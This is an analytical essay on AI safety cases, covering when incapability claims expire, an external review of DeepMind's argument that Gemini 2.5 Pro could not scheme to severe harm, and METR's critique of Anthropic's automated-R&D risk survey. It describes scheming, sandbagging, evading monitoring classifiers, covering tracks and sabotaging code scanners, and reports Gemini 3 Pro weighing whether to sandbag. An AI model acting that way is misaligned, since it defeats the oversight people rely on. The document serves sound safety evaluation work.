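Even an accurate date marks only the point where a model succeeds half the time on typical tasks of a given length. The dangerous task may be easier for models than its length suggests. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker may also accept one success in ten. The developer should therefore set the threshold well below the length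 of the dangerous task, or use the horizon for a lower success rate.

The doubling time also describes the best models available at each date, rather than one model as it ages. The calculation therefore estimates when a leading developer's newest model is likely to cross the threshold, which is the relevant date if the old result will cover successors. A fixed model will probably improve more slowly, through better tools and more computing power. A company behind the leaders could improve faster than the trend while it catches up.

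### Where the extrapolation can fail

Forecasts of AI progress have often been too low. Using data up to April 2026, researchers made a median forecast that models working without written reasoning could pass a seven-minute time horizon by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that when the same researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they estimated that its horizon was already between eight minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. This matters for any safety argument that assumes a model must write down its reasoning before it can do something dangerous.

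In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest software horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Although the task sets differ, 27 hours is close to her original guess. A developer should therefore be careful about replacing a trend because of one surprising model.

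Sudden jumps are harder to plan for. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what the public could get them to do.

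Steady improvement can produce a jump like this when a task has many steps. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and the model must get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it will finish about 3% of its attempts. At 98% per step, it will finish about 52%. A developer who recorded only finished attacks would see the model go from almost harmless to dangerous, even though its success rate per step had risen by only eight percentage points.

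A single model release can use up most of the time a claim has left. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A developer who had set a claim to expire after 7.2 months, just before a jump of that size, would have had almost no time left.

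Progress could also speed up because AI systems are helping to build their successors. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The latest doubling times may already include some of this speedup. If the pace doubled again, all the expiry periods in the table would halve.

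Others think the usual charts overstate progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolation had suggested.

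AI models also did poorly in METR's own tests on less clear-cut work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. If a harm depends on long, ambiguous work, such as directing a research programme, an expiry date based on software benchmarks may be much too early. This does not apply to hacking, where success is easy to check.

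The pace may also differ between fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models to improve. A developer making a claim about biology or manipulation should not assume that the software doubling time applies.

Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted while models were in the easier range would overstate later progress.

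Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Tenfold annual growth means doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate METR reported in November. The slowdown may still come, but a developer should not count on it when setting an expiry date.

### Margins, retests and monitoring

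Because of these errors, a developer needs a safety margin as well as a date. Davidson and colleagues recommend treating a test result as a lower bound and applying protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level. They cite Anthropic's 2023 approach, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10% of the time, and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. In example guidelines for elicitation, METR (2024) similarly recommends measuring what a model could do after a plausible amount of further enhancement.

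A developer that tests less often needs a larger margin between the model's measured horizon and the danger threshold. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow by a factor of about 1.8 in three months. If the test might also have understated ability by half, the threshold should be at least 3.6 times the measured horizon when tests are three months apart, and more than six times when they are six months apart.

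The developer also has to finish the retest early enough to restore safeguards, if needed, before the claim expires. If testing takes two weeks and restoring safeguards takes two months, the developer has to start the retest within about 4.7 months for a claim that expires after 7.2 months, and within about five weeks for one that expires after 3.6 months.

Retesting can be expensive because stronger models need longer tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. A developer could run a short automated test on every checkpoint and run the full set of tasks only at scheduled retests and after events that cast doubt on the old result.

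| Event | Why the developer should retest |
|---|---|
| A new checkpoint, even under the same name | The old result describes different weights |
| New tools, memory, live access or a larger token budget | The same weights may now be able to do the task |
| Customers gain the ability to fine-tune the model | Cheap training may bring out or add abilities |
| A similar model does unexpectedly well on a related test | The model was probably more likely to be capable than the developer had assumed |
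| A user succeeds at part of the dangerous task | The tests may have missed the ability |
| Someone steals the weights | The developer can no longer limit how people use them |

If a user completes the whole dangerous task, the claim is false, and the developer should restore the safeguards immediately, without a retest.

Monitoring real use helps a developer notice such events. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers analyse a hosted model's inputs and outputs, then restrict features or limit access when they see a risky enhancement. They think this could reduce the need for a large safety margin, but it can do so only if the monitoring would catch dangerous use in time. A skilled attacker may split an attack into harmless-looking requests, and a developer learns little from finding no misuse if its monitoring could not have recognised such attacks.

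Finally, the developer needs a way to restore safeguards. It should build and test the filters before it decides to leave them off, and keep the ability to restrict tools, limit accounts or withdraw the model. Customers who have built products around an unrestricted model will object to new restrictions, so their contracts should allow for such changes from the start.

### Why an open release has no expiry date

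A developer that has published a model's weights can still retest the model and warn people about what it finds. But it cannot recall copies of the weights or restore safeguards that other people have removed, as AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out.

An incapability claim for an open release has to hold for as long as people use copies of the model, with whatever tools and training methods they later invent. Stolen weights create the same problem, which METR gave in 2024 as one reason for a safety margin.

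This standard is arguably too strict. By the time better tools make an old model dangerous, attackers will probably have newer models that are even more dangerous, so the old one adds little risk. This argument is most convincing when the newer models are also available without safeguards. If they are available only behind filters and access limits, an unguarded old model may be the best an attacker can get.

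In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models trailed closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June. The delay gives defenders some notice of what attackers will soon be able to do without restrictions.

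Part of a developer's safety case can expire even if the model has not changed, because the case may depend on a cyber risk analysis that goes out of date. For example, the developer may have assumed that a certain kind of target is too well defended for its model to attack. After AISI published the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was likely to be out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*.

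### Safety cases that change after release

A safety case that a company writes only once, at release, cannot account for later changes. Buhl and colleagues called for technical and policy research on when and how developers should update their cases after deployment. The template by Goemans and colleagues already requires developers to revise the case when a new type of attack appears.

The same approach could work for test results. For each result, the developer would record the checkpoint, the tools and token budget, the assumed doubling time and the expiry date. It would also list as defeaters the events that trigger a retest, and assign someone to check for them. When one occurred, that person could see which claims depended on the result and which safeguards the developer had relaxed because of those claims.

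The case also has to specify what happens when a retest is late. If the claim stays in force until someone disproves it, a developer can keep its lighter safeguards by delaying the test. The developer has a reason to test on time if the claim lapses on its expiry date and the stronger safeguards return automatically. Anthropic's version 2.2 policy was similarly cautious about inconclusive tests.

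## Reviewing a finished case: DeepMind's claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme to severe harm

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, published in May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in unusual detail that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. They built proxy tasks for the abilities that scheming would require, tested the model on them, and listed reasons they might be wrong. Almost a year later, six outsiders published a review of this incapability argument.

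### The argument and its tests

The argument assumes that the model is misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developer did not intend. It then runs:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So it could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

If H stands for causing severe harm, S for stealth and A for situational awareness, the premises are H → (S ∧ A) and ¬S ∨ ¬A, and the conclusion is ¬H. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

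DeepMind's researchers considered the harm a model might do by sabotaging code, research or people's decisions. To argue that a model would need stealth to do this, they compared it with employees. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the companies they work for, so a model under similar oversight would have to be about as stealthy as those people. They described the need for situational awareness as expert consensus, citing two works on how misaligned AI systems might come to deceive their developers.

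To support the second premise, they wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, some of which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes. In a stealth test called "Strategic Rule Breaking", the model works in customer support and has to resolve as many tickets as it can. Breaking the rules is faster, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so the model has to work out how the checks operate and exploit the gaps. In "Max Tokens", a situational awareness test, a configuration file limits how much the model can write at once. The model can finish its task only by noticing the limit and editing the file.

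Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven situational awareness tests, according to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

The researchers themselves named many reasons the argument might fail. A model with superhuman coding or hacking skills might do harm that its overseers could not understand, so it would not need to hide the harm well. It could act faster than people and would have more opportunities. Companies might also watch it less closely than they watch employees, because close oversight costs money and nobody can read all the code it writes. The tests might be too hard or too narrow, the model might have been sandbagging, better scaffolding might bring out more ability, and the scores from people were few and noisy. The researchers still expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months.

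### How the reviewers worked

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the review and its results. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. They worked from published documents, except that DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft.

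Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. The team then examined the case's purpose and scope, drew a model of the system, and made its own list of routes to severe harm. Next, it went through the argument step by step, looking for defeaters. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the evidence does not justify the conclusion. Throughout, the reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the tendency of people who write a case to look for support for it.

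Much of the review could have gone faster. After pooling their notes from the first reading, the reviewers could already see many of the problems they later analysed in detail. With closer contact, they could have sent the case back then and asked for the missing information instead of spending weeks reconstructing it. Speed matters when a claim is supposed to hold for only four months. A three-month review that began on the day of publication would have left one month to use the result, and this review appeared in April 2026, long after the four months were over.

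### What the claim covers

The reviewers first checked what the main claim meant, because they could not judge the evidence for it otherwise. According to a diagram in the paper, the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The claim in the text is narrower and covers only severe harm from scheming by a model that DeepMind uses internally. Someone who read only the diagram might think that DeepMind had also ruled out severe harm from misuse or honest mistakes.

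DeepMind had not defined severe harm either. Its researchers had described it in an earlier paper as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The reviewers also could not tell what the "model" included. In everyday use, Gemini 2.5 Pro might have tools, memory and permissions, with monitors and people checking its work. The reviewers drew a diagram of a system with eleven such components and concluded that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model. It was also unclear whether "internal" use meant one research laboratory or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products that billions of people rely on. The safety case would need to be much stronger for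 the whole of Google, because far more could go wrong.

The time limit had a different weakness. DeepMind had not listed any events that would end the claim early, even though the argument relied on the absence of some abilities that DeepMind was working to give its models. These included planning, awareness of the surroundings and an understanding of what people believe, all of which make an AI product more useful.

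### Whether severe harm takes exceptional stealth

The reviewers looked for routes to severe harm that DeepMind's first premise had left out. Some don't involve scheming. In one scenario, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access, the agent submits a bad change to a server's configuration, and Google Cloud fails for many customers. The scenario is a good objection to the diagram's wording, but not to a claim about scheming.

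A more serious objection is that a scheming model could get part of what it needs from its surroundings. It doesn't have to work out where it is running if its instructions, tools or stored notes contain that information. It also needs less stealth if it can spread an attack over many file reads and configuration changes, none of which would look suspicious on its own. Or it might weaken the tools DeepMind uses to check later models, for example by making a code scanner skip certain files. The reviewers thought this last route would probably take situational awareness but not exceptional stealth, because people cannot closely check that much code. They rated its plausibility as low to moderate, but rising.

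They also offered historical counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both disasters happened without stealth, because one bad change got past ordinary checks at a point where it could do enormous damage.

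These were accidents, while DeepMind's argument is about deliberate sabotage. But they refute one supporting claim as DeepMind worded it, that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm". They are also relevant to sabotage, because somebody could submit the same faulty update on purpose. The same code would presumably pass the same checks, and the saboteur could call it a mistake afterwards. The saboteur would need to hide only the motive, which does not take great skill at deception.

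But a disastrous change is much easier to recognise afterwards than to plan. Companies make huge numbers of software changes, and very few cause a disaster. A saboteur would have to know in advance which fault would both pass the checks and do great damage. That takes technical skill more than stealth, so the accidents still count against DeepMind's premise, but they do not show that a model has this skill. The engineers at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital also did not try to continue the damage once people noticed it. To gain lasting control, or to cause harm that took months to prepare, a model would have to stay hidden for much longer. DeepMind's comparison with employees is more convincing for harms of that kind.

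The counterexample also depends on how much harm counts as severe, which DeepMind had not said. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The costs of CrowdStrike's outage were above it, but the outage probably did not significantly harm humanity. So the counterexample works if severe harm means a very expensive incident and probably fails if it means a catastrophe.

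The reviewers mention a more relevant example only in passing. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion after a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, built up and concealed enormous unauthorised positions. He deliberately evaded oversight, although he did not intend the loss. If his methods of concealment were ordinary, the case counts against DeepMind's premise more directly than any accident could. DeepMind said that "threat modelling and examples" supported the premise, but the reviewers found no worked examples in the paper. A study of insiders who deliberately evaded oversight, including those their employers caught, would have been a good way to supply them.

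The second counter-case gives another reason to doubt the comparison with employees. DeepMind had not specified who would review the model's work, how quickly they could step in or who could shut the model down. Copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once, which a group of employees is less likely to do, and people who check a machine's output tend to get tired or trust it too much. DeepMind had raised some of these worries itself but had not explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

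If severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth, DeepMind's conclusion could still be true. The first premise would shrink to H → A, and a model without situational awareness would still be unable to cause severe harm. The accidents aren't counterexamples to this version, because the engineers involved knew where they were working. But the argument would then depend entirely on the situational awareness tests, which the reviewers found surprisingly narrow.

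### What the tests can support

For each claim about the tests, the reviewers asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They tried to express the answers as numbers but found the estimates too subjective, so they used words instead.

| Claim | How strongly the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderately |
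| The model did worse than people on the stealth tests | Moderately |
| The model lacks stealth at the level of the best humans | Weakly |
| The model failed the situational awareness tests | Moderately |
| A model that fails these tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weakly |
| The model lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weakly |

The evidence supports claims about performance on the tests better than claims about what the model could do in real use. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests require the same insight, that the model has to change a configuration file before it can finish its task. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Most of the tests take place in a single session, so they cannot detect awareness that builds up as a model stores notes about its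 surroundings.

A model may also fail these tests for reasons unrelated to awareness. It might notice the limit on its output but give up too soon or use the tools badly. That failure is still some evidence of weakness, since a clumsy agent is less dangerous than a skilful one. But the model would already have the awareness, and better scaffolding could correct the clumsiness.

The stealth tests were more varied, but the reviewers thought only two of the five, "Cover Your Tracks" and "Classifier Evasion", gave much support to DeepMind's claim. In the first, the model has to find an opportunity for subversion, take it and remove the evidence. In the second, it has to word forbidden content so that a monitoring system does not flag it. A poor score on a third test, "Strategic Rule Breaking", might only mean that the model plans badly. The reviewers judged the other two, "Oversight Pattern"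 and "Decision Sabotage", to be weak evidence against the claim. In DeepMind's own results for Decision Sabotage, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

DeepMind needed the model to lack only one of the two abilities, stealth or situational awareness. This strengthens the argument less than it seems to, because a model that deliberately failed one set of tests would probably fail the other as well. If there were a 90% chance that the model lacked stealth and, independently, a 90% chance that it lacked situational awareness, the chance that it lacked at least one would be 99%. But if there is a 5% chance that it has both abilities and is hiding them, the chance that it lacks at least one cannot be higher than 95%, however badly it does on the tests.

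The reviewers criticised DeepMind for naming sandbagging as a defeater but doing nothing to rule it out. When Google DeepMind tested a later model, Gemini 3 Pro, it ran automated checks for sandbagging and had people read transcripts. The model sometimes recognised that it was in an artificial setting. In the Classifier Evasion test, it considered whether to "sandbag" and complete only its ordinary tasks, then decided to pursue its assigned secret goal. Google DeepMind found no actual sandbagging, which is somewhat reassuring, but reading transcripts is least reliable for a model that can sandbag without writing about it.

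In their first counter-case, the reviewers argued that testing a model from the outside can never be enough when the possible harm is severe, because safety engineers then typically have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. Testers relying only on unsuccessful attempts would need about three billion in a row to show this with 95% confidence. The arithmetic is right, but no safety case for an advanced AI model could meet this standard through testing, so the standard does not help distinguish a good set of tests from a bad one.

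The third counter-case contains a more practical suggestion. Developers should add evidence about how they work, such as how they control changes to a model, whether the model could tamper with the software that tests it, and who can stop a release. This evidence would make it more likely that the version in use is the one the developer tested, and that somebody acts when the test result stops being valid, but it would not show that the model is weak.

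### Whether a research paper should meet the standard for a release

The reviewers acknowledged that they had judged the case as support for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used it for one. Some of their complaints make sense only by that standard, because a research paper on a new kind of argument can reasonably leave out a hazard log, a numerical target for acceptable risk and evidence about the company's safety culture. Other complaints would apply to any paper. An undefined central term, an unsupported premise about oversight and eleven tests that amount to about three would weaken the argument even if nobody relied on it.

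Google's documents did not make clear how much the company relied on the argument. The *Gemini 2.5* report listed the test results beside those for weapons and hacking, and concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a significant risk of severe harm. Two months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", with no explicit criteria for accepting risk.

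In November 2025, Google DeepMind used the argument to interpret outside testers' finding that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The company's experts concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. It had solved one of four stealth tests and three of eleven situational awareness tests. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in around 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% under more aggressive automated testing. An inability argument does not depend on a model's good behaviour, but findings like these make it more important that the argument is right.

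The next version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), appeared in April, ten days before the review. It replaced the illustrative levels with a formal one for stealth and situational awareness, and it treats a model below every level as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, criticises the new level's definition as vague and finds it unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. So by 2026 it was fair to hold this kind of argument to the standard of a deployment decision, though it would be unfair to blame the original paper for not including everything such a decision needs.

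The reviewers also praised DeepMind for making a clear claim that avoided the harder problem of proving the model had good intentions, setting out its reasoning in a form that others could challenge, and designing thoughtful tests that it published for anyone to use. They found it unusually frank about its doubts, and thought most of the gaps reflected the state of the field rather than a failing specific to DeepMind. A company that publishes no argument avoids this kind of criticism, but its reasoning isn't necessarily better.

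The review also has limits. Robin Bloomfield, a co-author, helped develop the method that the team applied, and some of the review's objections concern departures from that method's rules. The counter-cases were also not meant to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm, so the model may well have been as harmless as DeepMind believed, even if the published argument did not establish this.

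### Reusing the argument outside Google

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to build on DeepMind's case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that wants to use a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. In other industries, a manufacturer can often base part of its safety case on a component supplier's, so Barrett and colleagues tried to use DeepMind's case in the same way.

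DeepMind's argument did not transfer well to RobotCorp. RobotCorp could not accept a single death or a loss of more than $10 million, which is far below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. DeepMind also assumed that its own staff would oversee the model, but a customer that buys the model does not get that oversight.

For this reason, Barrett and colleagues suggest that the original was arguably a control case rather than an inability case. This seems largely right. By DeepMind's reasoning, a model needs exceptional stealth only because people are watching it, whereas an inability argument in Clymer and colleagues' sense has to hold with every restriction removed. A company that cited the stealth branch to justify relaxing its oversight would therefore be removing what that branch depends on. The situational awareness branch comes closer to a real inability claim, since DeepMind presented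 that ability as a requirement in its own right.

The team kept the inability argument as one of three supports for RobotCorp's safety case, along with physical limits on the robots and strict checks on the agent's code. It found that many of the defeaters would be fatal to an inability argument on its own but were less serious for a case that relied mainly on controls. It recommended removing the inability argument from any later version.

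Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both papers, so this does not independently confirm the review. It also doesn't show that the controls would succeed where the inability argument failed. The team had not yet gathered evidence for the new controls, and had changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on making it safe.

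## Judging incapability when the tests no longer set a limit

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed most of DeepMind's tests, so DeepMind at least had failures to argue from. Developers of stronger models often have none because their tests are saturated, meaning that models score too high for the results to show an upper limit to what they can do.

A model that passes may still lack the dangerous ability, because a good proxy task is no harder than the real one and may be much easier. The developer therefore doesn't know whether the model has the ability. It could write harder tests, but these are expensive and models may soon pass them too. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimated, tasks eight times as long as the best model can manage today will be within reach in about 11 months. The developer could instead assume that the model has the ability and strengthen its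 safeguards, or keep claiming that the model is too weak and support the claim with staff opinion, everyday use, trends in progress or expert judgement.

Anthropic has responded to strong results differently in different fields. It applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because the model did so well in biology that the company was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. When a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, did well on tests of AI research, Anthropic kept the incapability claim and looked for other support for it.

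### A survey instead of a test

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers the danger that AI systems take over research and development (R&D) in important fields, including AI itself. This could speed up progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries or, if the systems had dangerous aims, to end human control. Anthropic called the risk "very low" because Opus 4.6 could not do this R&D. It considered that reason sufficient, so it did not separately discuss the model's behavior.

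| Evidence about Opus 4.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering test | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average |
| Internal tests of improving machine-learning code | At or near saturation on most tasks |
| Internal tests based on small research projects | Scored 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought the model met the threshold |
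| Trend in the improvement of Anthropic's models | Roughly steady for about a year, with low confidence |

Only the first test still left much room for higher scores, and it covered programming, which is only part of research. On the third test, a score below a certain threshold would have let Anthropic rule out that the model matched a new researcher, but the model had passed that threshold. The tests' designer had set the threshold by judgement. Passing it did not prove that the model was as good as a researcher, but Anthropic could no longer use the test to show that it was worse.

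The judgment therefore depended mostly on the survey, which asked whether better scaffolding and tools could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months.

In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults with this survey. The most serious was that the lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same unanimous answer as sixteen who put it at 1%. A 40% chance would be far too high for a risk that Anthropic called very low, so even honest, well-informed answers could not have supported that conclusion.

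The wording may also have pushed people towards that answer. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was a main input into deciding whether the model needed the next safety level. The crucial question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Even so, five of the sixteen did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with the eleven whose answers implied less risk. Nobody would have noticed if some of them had also misunderstood the question, so the follow-up could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

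One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and METR criticised this as counting a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have said that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. The difference is small, but it matters more because there were only sixteen participants and the report used their agreement to rule out that the model met the threshold.

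METR also doubted that staff could answer the question well. It had run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and did not trust people's own estimates of such effects. It was especially sceptical that people could judge how much further elicitation might improve a model they had used only briefly. Some of the staff's experience was also with earlier versions of Opus 4.6.

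Even a perfect answer to the survey question would not have settled the matter. METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress enormously without fully replacing researchers. AI systems might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose what to study. Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry covered dramatic acceleration as well as full automation, but the survey question was about replacing a person. METR also wanted Anthropic to justify treating AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields. It thought this was probably right but that Anthropic had not shown it.

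The staff's comments are more useful than the count. Staff reported that Opus 4.6 could not manage a week of ambiguous work by itself, lacked the company knowledge it would need to set priorities, and was poor at revising a plan when it learned something new. A reader can ask whether each weakness would stop the model from automating research, and testers can check whether the next model still has it.

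### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, though it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. By the time it finished its review, it also had results from its own tests, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

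METR graded the quality of Anthropic's reasoning separately from whether it agreed with each claim. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate R&D and that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found significant problems in the reasoning for both. It was uncertain whether the inability to fully automate R&D was enough to make the risk low.

Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 is probably true, given everything known about the matter from any source. But the company's February case does not establish it, because the evidence and reasoning in that case are not enough to persuade a careful reader who starts out doubtful.

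A developer's method of argument matters even when its conclusion is true, because the developer will use the same method on the next model. A useful test of the method is whether it would have given a different answer if the conclusion had been false. If there had been a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, and staff had judged this correctly, the survey result would still have been the same.

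Anthropic could fairly defend its own belief by replying that a published report is only a summary. It gave METR more evidence in private, including examples of the model's mistakes and the results of internal monitoring, and METR agreed that this made the risk look lower. But even after seeing this evidence, METR thought it needed evidence from outside Anthropic to be confident that the risk was very low.

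The outside evidence also came too late to support the original decision. METR (2026) had relied on similar evidence in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's separate argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed, but said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of its abilities.

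Public use is good evidence in some ways, because users try many things no test team would think of. But a company that releases a model to find out whether the release is safe has to decide before it has that evidence. There is no such evidence for a model that stays inside the company. Anthropic's August report covers one unreleased system, "Model 2", that the company has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

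### Hard tasks and remaining weaknesses

In June, METR (2026) tried to find a quick upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's ability by giving it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, some of them centred on R&D. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR concluded that it could not set an upper bound with these tasks. It would have to develop more hard tasks to set one by testing alone.

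METR nevertheless thought that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" for leading projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On a more open-ended research task, the model had chosen poorly which measures of success and which information to focus on. The results also looked consistent with the usual pace of progress, and limited information from Anthropic supported this.

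These are reasonable grounds for a best guess, and METR said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information. The weakest part is the inference from the trend. It concludes that Mythos 5 was probably still some way from automating weeks of research, but it assumes that the model was no further ahead of its predecessor than usual. Tests that cannot set an upper limit on a model's abilities are poor at confirming that assumption.

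By September, METR was relying even more on substitutes. For its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) mainly used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one of its staff, and background trends. METR also had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. METR probably learned more this way than it would have from another set of tasks without a ceiling, but it was an outside evaluator judging Anthropic's claim mostly on information from Anthropic.

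The weaknesses that METR saw in Mythos 5 resemble those Anthropic's staff had reported in Opus 4.6, which makes it less likely that they come from one badly designed test. They are mostly in choosing what to do and judging what matters, and a human researcher can do both for the models. They are therefore a good reason to doubt that these models could replace a researcher, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they could make a company's researchers several times faster.

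### When the threshold is the speed of research

By August, Anthropic had changed what it needed to judge. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a two-part threshold in the company's July policy. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI's contribution, rather than something like faster growth in computing power, must also be a plausible cause.

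This deals with METR's objection that research could speed up before AI replaced researchers, but it makes the threshold harder to test. Testing a model can't show how fast a whole company is progressing, so Anthropic has to compare its recent progress with its past progress and estimate how much of the difference is due to AI.

In the August report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence than before. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products, and AI had made research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not yet believe it had doubled the pace.

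The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it still seemed plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions were accurate, but a reader of the public version could easily have thought the company was comfortably below the threshold.

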